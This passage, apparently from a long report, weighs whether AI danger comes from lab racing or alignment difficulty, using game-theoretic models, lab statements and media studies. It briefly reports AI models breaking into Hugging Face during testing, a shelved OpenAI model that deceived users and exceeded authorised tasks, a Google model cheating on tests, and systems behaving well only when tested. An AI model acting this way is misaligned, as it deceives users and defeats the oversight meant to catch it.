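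This evidence shows that Anthropic pursued the technology it warned about, which Amodei doesn't deny. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic could have stopped without giving the lead to a less careful company.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the frontier starts a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

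He admits to a "real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both admissions to argue that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safer, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

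The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Nobody can observe how those competitors would have behaved, or how much more slowly they would have developed AI, without Anthropic.

In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in a post on X, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed nine choices from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but improved safety. Anthropic had refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and supported chip export controls. It had clashed with the US Department of War, and its safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them. It had also supported SB 53, a California AI safety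 law, and pledged stock to a public benefit fund.

His strongest example was Mythos, a class of Claude models that can find and exploit security flaws. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had these models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

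Calvin had a list of nine complaints, and Amodei's answers to them were uneven:

- **Chips, computing deals and automated research.** Calvin cited Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its heavy spending on using Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated the call for pacing. But this ordinary business is what the race consists of, so the answer doesn't do much to rebut the charge.
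- **Weaker pledges.** Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow or stop by itself if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable, and had added a second safety framework that Calvin considered weaker. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility.
- **Public statements and lobbying.** These included a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws, a letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude, and the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled these better, and took responsibility.

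Mowshowitz accepted that the nine choices were costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic's hand in several of them.

The Mythos delay supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, but it also shows that Anthropic had enough freedom to make them. The more a company says it has slowed down in the past, the harder it is for the company to blame competition when it goes ahead. Critics who hold Anthropic responsible for its speed are applying Amodei's own standard, since he wrote that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and that building it too fast is "reckless".

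### What the prisoner's dilemma can test

Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two AI companies. Its rival faces the same choice and payoffs.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

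If its rival slows, a company earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, the company earns 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. The company therefore races in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so each earns 1 when both could have earned 3 by slowing.

A company in this position will race while sincerely asking for an agreement that stops everyone from racing. If competitive pressure is the cause, we should therefore expect company leaders to speed ahead while calling for a slowdown, as Amodei and Pachocki have done. This behavior doesn't by itself show that they are reckless or insincere.

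But a company in this dilemma should also welcome rules that bind both it and its rivals, because they would raise its payoff from 1 to 3. A company's lobbying is therefore a better test than its speed of whether competition is to blame. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused tech companies of long saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In the same Axios report, OpenAI says that it is developing safeguards that no law yet requires, such as a formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, admits that OpenAI doesn't have such a policy yet and adds that it is not alone in this, but neither his remarks nor the planned safeguards address the lobbying.

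Opposing one bill doesn't prove that a company opposes every binding rule. It may think the bill is badly written or prefer a national law, and opposing required audits is different from opposing limits on how fast AI is developed. The charge would be stronger if a company had fought every serious proposal without offering a comparable one.

Anthropic's record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute says the company refused to back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed key provisions, while Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. These are different bills, so both statements can be true. Anthropic also answered critics of its leaked draft bill. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal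 language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Amodei's race to the top would change the payoffs. Suppose a slower company's reputation for care attracts staff and customers worth 2. Slowing then earns 5 against a slow rival and 2 against a racing one, which is more than racing earns in either case, so the dilemma disappears. Amodei calls these effects "very strong". If they rewarded slowness as well as good safeguards, Anthropic would have no competitive reason to hurry. But his example concerns responsible practices, and he gives no evidence that recruits or customers prefer a company that releases its models later.

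The table also leaves out how far ahead a company is and how long it waits. To show that a company was reckless, critics need a case in which it knew of a danger, could have delayed without losing its position, and went ahead anyway. Defenders who blame competition need to show that the delay would have ruined the company's position and that its rivals would have created the same danger anyway. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who makes this excuse must do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

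### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI ran something close to this test in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. No rival had agreed to wait. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

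A company in the middle of the race could therefore hold back a flagship model for several weeks without an agreement. This is evidence against the strongest form of the competitive-pressure explanation, in which a company that slows down alone loses. Together with the Mythos delay and the training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, it suggests that the leading companies can slow down somewhat and sometimes do.

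How much restraint the decision took is less clear. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to shelve it. Shelving a model also doesn't stop a company from building the next one. It would take more restraint for a company to stop using AI to speed up its own research, because customers don't see that use and a rival may gain ground every week. OpenAI's decision to hold back a jump in mathematics is a small example of such restraint, but the only evidence for it is Pachocki's own account.

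Companies may also have less and less room to slow down. By October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the company was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it most needs extra time for alignment research.

Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. If so, the leading companies could provide a useful part of that time by themselves, and they are at fault if they don't. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In that case, even the most careful company would use up its lead long before it knew how to build superintelligence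 safely, though it could still be blamed for wasting the months it had.

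## Can the danger be divided between difficulty and racing?

Much of the danger comes from haste if Amodei is right about how much time is needed, but much less of it does if Lifland is right. Mathematical models of the race suggest that the danger can't be divided into percentages, such as 60% from racing and 40% from technical difficulty, even by someone who knows every number.

### How a race wears down safety

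In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

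A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, both at a safety level of *s* = 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* = 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. If both had started at 0.6, the gain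 would have been 0.006 and the loss still 0.005, so each would have cut its safety.

In general, the gain from cutting a little safety is proportional to *se*/μ, and the loss is proportional to 1/*n*. Setting them equal gives *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (μ) | Safety chosen (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
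| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0% |

In the last row, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while capabilities span five points, so recklessness gives little advantage. Armstrong and colleagues saw little hope of changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology. They had more hope of reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, and the number of teams through mergers.

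Their most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each of the two teams in the first row learns its own capability. The strongest possible team still chooses a safety level of 0.5, but every weaker team now knows that it is weaker and chooses a lower level. The chance is also about 67% if both teams know both capabilities, but in that case it is because the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. A team that is a tenth of a point ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

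Frontier labs publish test scores and can try each other's released models, so they are probably closer to the case where everyone knows everything. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, so labs should not necessarily hide their progress. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and keep it, whereas a real company might become more careful if it learned how dangerous its current system was.

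### Adding a problem that care can't fix

In this model, a team that takes every precaution runs no risk, so there is no danger without a race. Anyone who blames technical difficulty would reject that assumption, because they think nobody knows which precautions would be enough.

The missing danger is easy to add, though the 2013 paper does not do so. Let *d* be the chance that the AI causes a disaster even when its makers take every precaution. The AI then works with probability *s*(1 − *d*), so the risk is 1 − *s*(1 − *d*). The teams choose the same *s* as before, because the extra danger multiplies both the value of winning and the value of caution by 1 − *d*.

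With two teams and *d* = 0.5, the risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. It falls to 50% if the race ends and the builder takes every precaution, or if the race goes on but researchers solve the technical problem. Each remedy alone removes 25 points, but the two together remove all 75, which is more than the 50 points their separate effects add up to.

The other 25 points come from cases with two sufficient causes. Out of 100 such races, haste alone leads to disaster in 25, the unsolved problem alone in another 25, and in 25 more either would have been enough. Neither ending the race nor solving the problem would by itself prevent those last 25 disasters. So haste is enough to explain 50 of the 75 disasters, or two thirds, but ending it would prevent only 25, or one third. The same figures apply to difficulty.

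*Apportioning causal responsibility*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), starts with a case in which dividing an effect between its causes makes sense. A physicist can say whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because each force has its own law and its effect can be calculated separately. In the extended racing model, safety and the state of alignment research multiply, so asking how much of the danger comes from each is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

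It still makes sense to ask what would happen if one of them changed. The answer depends on how hard the problem is:

| Chance of disaster despite full care (*d*) | Risk with two teams racing | Risk if only the race ends | Risk if only the problem is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 95% | 50% |

The top row is roughly the world Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011, where a careful developer with plenty of time would very probably succeed. The bottom row is closer to Yudkowsky's, where ending the race hardly matters if somebody still builds the AI. A ban is different from ending the race, because if nobody builds the AI, it can't cause a disaster.

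### What this does to blame

The table implies that the harder alignment is, the less a company's haste adds to the danger. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless therefore have a weaker case for blaming a company for hurrying, but a stronger case for blaming it for building the system at all. Yudkowsky and Soares call even the more cautious companies reckless, and their diagnosis best supports that charge when it is about building the system at all.

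Blame doesn't always have to be divided into shares. A court in a negligence case usually finds a defendant either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that defendants should instead be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. Applying that principle to the example with *d* = 0.5 would require a way to measure contribution that gives one third, two thirds or something in between. Nobody can sue an unsolved scientific problem, so no company would pay for the share of the danger that a court assigned to difficulty.

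Economists have had the same trouble dividing up the race itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

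Two forces produce the difference. One is the contest, since a faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize. The other is that each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Gan calculates what happens when each force disappears first:

| Removed first | Risk falls from 75% to | Share of the 69-point gap due to the contest |
|---|---|---|
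| The contest | 12% | 91% |
| The uncounted hazard | 33% | 39% |

Both forces are necessary for such a fast race, so whichever is removed first gets most of the blame. Gan also gives the average of the two shares, 65%, which is a sensible convention but can't be observed. The average drops to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as they do in that example.

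### When each cause feeds the other

The extension above treats *d* as fixed, but a race could easily make the technical problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would shorten the time available for alignment, divert resources from safety research, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. Suppose that ending the race gave researchers enough time to lower *d* from 0.5 to 0.2. The risk would then fall from 75% to 20%, rather than to the 50% it would reach if *d* stayed at 0.5.

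This argument works only if more time makes AI safer. In Gan's model, a slower lab is safer because its safety researchers learn more before it reaches each new level of capability. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to a dangerous system, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose to slow down. So the case for slowing down assumes that the problem is hard enough that researchers haven't solved it but easy enough that they could. People who think it is harder than that have to argue for stopping, as MIRI does.

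Progress on safety can also speed up the race. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace. But safer technology gives them less reason to hold back. They raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. In the simpler extended model the teams didn't respond at all, so this effect depends on how their choices are modeled.

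*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that research alone would be enough. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, while the level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Tied firms can pause if they are only a little above it, but they race if they are far enough above it. Even if the safe level rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, racing at full speed remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

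### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In this model, if the same total budget is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

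They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms still race above that level, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account from the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether it took part or not, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Grace had argued that an executive who expects near-certain disaster gains nothing by racing. But if rivals will go ahead regardless, even a small chance of winning may be better than none.

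Like the prisoner's dilemma, this result supports the competitive-pressure version. The model also complicates the case for restricting computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it more dangerous only when there are many firms. With few firms, they make it safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances.

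The models differ on how rivals respond when one company commits to restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly promise to be slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too, much as Amodei hopes. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With the standard numbers, a small act of restraint gets no response, and even a large one achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Both results are based on assumed payoffs, not observations of real companies.

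Competition doesn't always make firms rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release risky systems too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait so that a rival makes the first mistakes. The frontier labs have so far behaved more like the first case.

### An objection to both diagnoses

Most of these models start from the assumption that powerful AI could well cause a catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it.

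Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies cut corners on safety to compete, but regard this as an old and treatable problem. Steamboat owners, mine operators, meatpackers and garment factories all did it because other people bore the cost of accidents. Once regulators made the companies bear that cost, "the race goes away". Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo, which was careful, did best, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media has turned out worse, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. They leave out military AI and focus mainly on how companies deploy AI, not on how they develop it.

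As for difficulty, they think that any system that took its orders too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and afterward.

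In the extended model's terms, they believe that ordinary regulation can bring *s* close to 1 and that *d* may well be zero. The first belief relies heavily on the industrial examples. Steamboat inspectors could learn from one explosion how to prevent the next, which is not possible if the first serious accident is also the last. Making companies pay for the harm they cause may not be enough, either. When Gan makes each lab count all of the hazard from its own research, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, but it stays well above 6% because the labs are still competing for the prize.

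AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. They argue that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of these are the AI labs, which adopt their own systems immediately and face little regulation. They agree that monitoring and access controls are valuable while AI is near human level. But they compare using these controls against a much more capable AI to relying on a secure web connection when a national intelligence agency is targeting you. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

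They also attack the idea of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. This is a good objection to the label "speculative" but a weaker one to the idea behind it, since people at least know that nuclear weapons work.

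Events in 2026 gave each side some support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger comes mainly from deployment. But OpenAI then paused training, and it later shelved a different model that did badly in alignment tests, much as the paperclip story would predict. Neither episode is evidence about a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

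In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project forecasts smooth growth that becomes extremely fast, not a discontinuity. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. If it is right, people waiting for a sudden jump before they change their minds may never see one.

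## Which diagnosis did journalists and their readers take up?

Journalists have written about an AI race for more than a decade, but usually without blaming it for AI risk. A newspaper can report that Google is trying to catch up with OpenAI, or that the United States wants to stay ahead of China, without suggesting that anyone is neglecting safety. Several research teams have measured AI coverage on a large scale, but they counted topics, tones and harms, not causes. The best evidence on blame comes from particular articles and books, which show that some journalists took up the racing diagnosis but not how many.

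### A race without a culprit

The largest early count is *Contending Frames* (2021), by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and looked in these for four frames: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 uses, but in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3% of the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95% of such articles used none of the four frames, and many of those were plain financial reporting.

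The software counted a competition frame whenever AI was mentioned within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". This strict rule probably missed articles that described a race in other words. It also would have counted an executive's promise to win the AI race the same way as a campaigner's plea for everyone to leave it.

Many uses of the competition frame were probably boasts, since its biggest single source, with 380 uses, was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 30% of the total. Google was the organization mentioned most often alongside the frame, and Donald Trump was the person mentioned most often, so the count mixes business rivalry with rivalry between states. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh before them, Imbrie and colleagues worried about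 what talk of a race might cause. They thought it could undermine international cooperation on testing and safety, but they did not check whether journalists held the racers responsible for anything.

Of the four frames, "killer robots" is the closest to the difficulty diagnosis, because its search terms included "existential risk" and "human control". In one CNN report, for example, an American general warned against unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". He was talking about autonomous weapons and the ethical rules of war, though Yudkowsky could have used the same words.

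### Before and after ChatGPT

AI's technical shortcomings were the most common complaint about it in leading American newspapers shortly before ChatGPT's release. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Technical shortcomings came up in 53% of the articles, concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27%, and unforeseen risks or a "run-away train" in 9%. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

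Journalists had little need for either diagnosis at that time, because a reporter who doubts that AI can do what its makers promise has little reason to ask why it might destroy the world. The 27% isn't evidence that they took up the racing diagnosis either. A story about Google firing Timnit Gebru from its ethical AI team would probably belong in that category because it concerns a company's conduct, but it has nothing to do with a race.

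Coverage of AI changed quickly after ChatGPT's launch. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labeled 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each described, such as a warning, and by the role each participant played. Linguists call these labels frames too, but each covers much less than a diagnosis does. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

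Two annotators then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28–31% of the later sample. Worries about particular abuses, such as fraud, also grew.

These figures show that journalists, or the people they quoted, increasingly described AI as dangerous, but not who or what they blamed. Someone who says "AI could wipe out humanity" is describing AI as the danger, whether they blame an unsolved technical problem or a careless company. The pause letter came out in the later period, and an article repeating its warnings would have raised the danger count even if it left out both causes the signers gave.

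### Harms around the world

Two later studies cover more countries and a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and classify harms in English-language news from 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% covered legal risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and 7.24% covered existential risks.

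That last category is broader than the difficulty diagnosis because it combines misaligned AI with loss of control, war and the use of nuclear weapons. The classification also had categories for weak governance and concentrated power, which might have included some stories about corporate racing. Allaham and colleagues left both out of the results because GPT-4o did not identify them well enough.

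In a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos came closer to measuring causes. They sorted the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries using the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. One of its subcategories, "competitive dynamics", is almost exactly the racing diagnosis, in which developers or states rush to get ahead and so are more likely to release unsafe systems. Another covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

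GPT-4o could choose only among the repository's seven broad groups. One of these combines competitive dynamics with inequality, job losses and environmental damage, and another combines misalignment with ordinary unreliability. Within that second group, left-leaning outlets in the American sample tended to describe systems that lacked ability or had weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones described AI that might wipe out humanity.

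### A tempting comparison

The table lines up the categories that come nearest to each diagnosis.

| Study | Nearest to the racing diagnosis | Nearest to the difficulty diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues, articles from 2020 | Competition: 1.3% | Killer robots: 0.2% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Power, regulation and oversight: 27% | Unforeseen risk or "run-away train": 9% |
| Allaham and colleagues, US articles in the six-country study | Socioeconomic and environmental harms: 37.4% | System safety, failures and limitations: 20.1% |

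The figure for racing is larger in every row, but this doesn't show that journalists prefer the racing diagnosis. The middle column consists largely of articles about business competition, regulation and lost jobs, and the right-hand column of articles about weapons and software failures. An article that blamed reckless companies for an AI escaping human control might well be counted in the right-hand column, because the harm it describes is a loss of control.

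No published study appears to have coded articles by which cause of AI risk they name. The MIT repository has a second classification, by cause, which Allaham and colleagues did not use. It records whether a human or an AI system brings about a risk, and whether on purpose. Even this might not separate the two diagnoses, since both the AI and its makers are causes if an AI escapes because its makers hurried.

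To settle the question, researchers would have to take articles that mention an AI catastrophe and record whether each one gives a cause, whether the cause comes from the reporter or a source, and whether the article holds particular people responsible. The distinction between reporter and source matters because a reporter can quote a campaigner's diagnosis without accepting it.

### How the press told the story

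Without such a study, this section relies on individual news reports. The New York Times covered the pause letter in March 2023 under the headline "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I., Citing 'Profound Risks to Society'". Readers who saw only the headline did not learn what had caused the danger.

Nine days later the paper published "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution". Its reporters, Nico Grant and Karen Weise, described how two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the company from launching its chatbot. They also printed the Microsoft email about an "absolutely fatal error" that advocates later quoted. The article comes close to fully adopting the recklessness version. The headline is in the newspaper's own voice, the word "choose" implies that the companies could have done otherwise, and the reporters investigated how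 caution had been set aside. But the Google reviewers feared that the chatbot would make inaccurate and dangerous statements, not that it would cause extinction.

Books followed, including Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), which tells the history of modern AI through the rivalry between Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. It describes how each came to depend on a technology giant for money and computing power. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) follows OpenAI and compares the leading companies to colonial empires that extract data, labor and natural resources. The subtitle of its British edition refers to a "reckless race for total domination".

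Both journalists made competition and ambition central, but Hao was concerned mainly with people whom AI companies were already harming, such as poorly paid workers in Kenya who labeled disturbing text. Many critics on the left accept all of that and still think the risk of extinction is a fantasy. The difficulty diagnosis also had a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was a New York Times bestseller in 2025, so a technical argument can find readers. But its authors are advocates who had made the case for years, so the book doesn't show that journalists took up the diagnosis.

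In the second half of 2026, the competitive-pressure diagnosis became common in the news, partly because the companies themselves offered it. Axios used the headlines "AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown" and "Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race". Both present the labs as trapped by competition, which is how the labs described themselves, and neither marks that description as a quotation. Axios tested the labs' account to some extent by reporting Alex Bores's complaint about the industry's lobbying.

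When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, by contrast, the headlines of both Nolan's report and Calcalist's included his phrase "gambling with our lives". The phrase fits the recklessness version, but the accusation is Coxon's, so these headlines are weaker evidence of what the journalists believed.

### Why rivalry is easier to report

A race between companies gives journalists events to report. Companies launch products, poach each other's staff and sue each other, and each event has a date and people a reporter can call. When Google's chief executive issued a "code red" over ChatGPT, The New York Times could report it as a threat to Google's search business, and neither reporters nor readers needed to know how a language model works. An unsolved technical problem may produce no news for months, because it isn't news that researchers still don't know how to solve it.

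A reporter can also compare documents and talk to employees to confirm that a company released a model early. To check whether alignment is nearly impossible, the reporter would have to settle a dispute among specialists, some of whom think the question is confused. An editor close to deadline will trust the story about the early release more.

Reporters' choice of sources has a similar effect. Of the 208 articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 cited somebody from a company and eight cited an activist. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles in which no source had a stake. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences about leaders and about what people had said became relatively more common after ChatGPT's launch, so coverage relied more on prominent speakers just as the companies began to compete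 openly. Executives can easily talk about their rivals, but they have less reason to say that nobody knows how to control their products.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they concluded that journalists presented AI as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggled for power. This agrees with Gamson's view that news needs characters with motives. They also found that journalists treated AI's arrival as inevitable, even if its course was uncertain. The characters in such a drama can fight over who controls AI but can't stop it, which fits the competitive-pressure version better than the recklessness version. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests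 of the big technology companies by presenting AI this way, and should have given more space to people who wanted to resist it.

Technical problems get coverage when they take the form of an event or a contest. The Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra described a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which are the kinds of problems the difficulty diagnosis is about. The story was news because OpenAI had shelved a product it planned to release within weeks. Similarly, French coverage presented Gray Swan's shortcut tests as a story about Google's model cheating. In both cases, reporters wrote about one company, although the underlying problem affects the whole industry.

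### Whom AI professionals hold responsible

People who work with AI are not much clearer about responsibility. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts with 57 interviews, 30 from 2021 and 27 from 2023. Thirteen people took part in both rounds. The participants, found through AI events on LinkedIn, included managers, data scientists, researchers and a salesperson.

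The text analysis grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics. The topic that the researchers labeled "Existential Risk" centers on words such as "destroy" and "wipe out". Another, "Competitive Advantage", centers on phrases such as "competitive edge" and "insights into", which seem closer to business advice than to warnings. Like the other large counts, this one can only show what people discuss, so it can't be used to determine what they blame.

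Interview participants largely agreed that AI was already having serious effects on society, but found it hard to say who was responsible for the bad ones. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said that developers build systems in so many layers that "no one has full accountability or understanding of the whole process". Divya first said that responsibility didn't lie with any specific group, and then that only developers knew the data well enough to remove bias from it. The most common answer was to blame the data, though Manish insisted that developers could not use it as an excuse.

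Paul served on a large international organization's AI ethics committee, which gave up without agreeing on any standard. He thought the members could have agreed on some basic principles, but they were frustrated that they couldn't treat AI as a moral agent. Marco, who worked on AI policy, said he told others they would have to choose between competing goals and that he would not hold either choice against them. The participants consistently left such decisions to somebody else.

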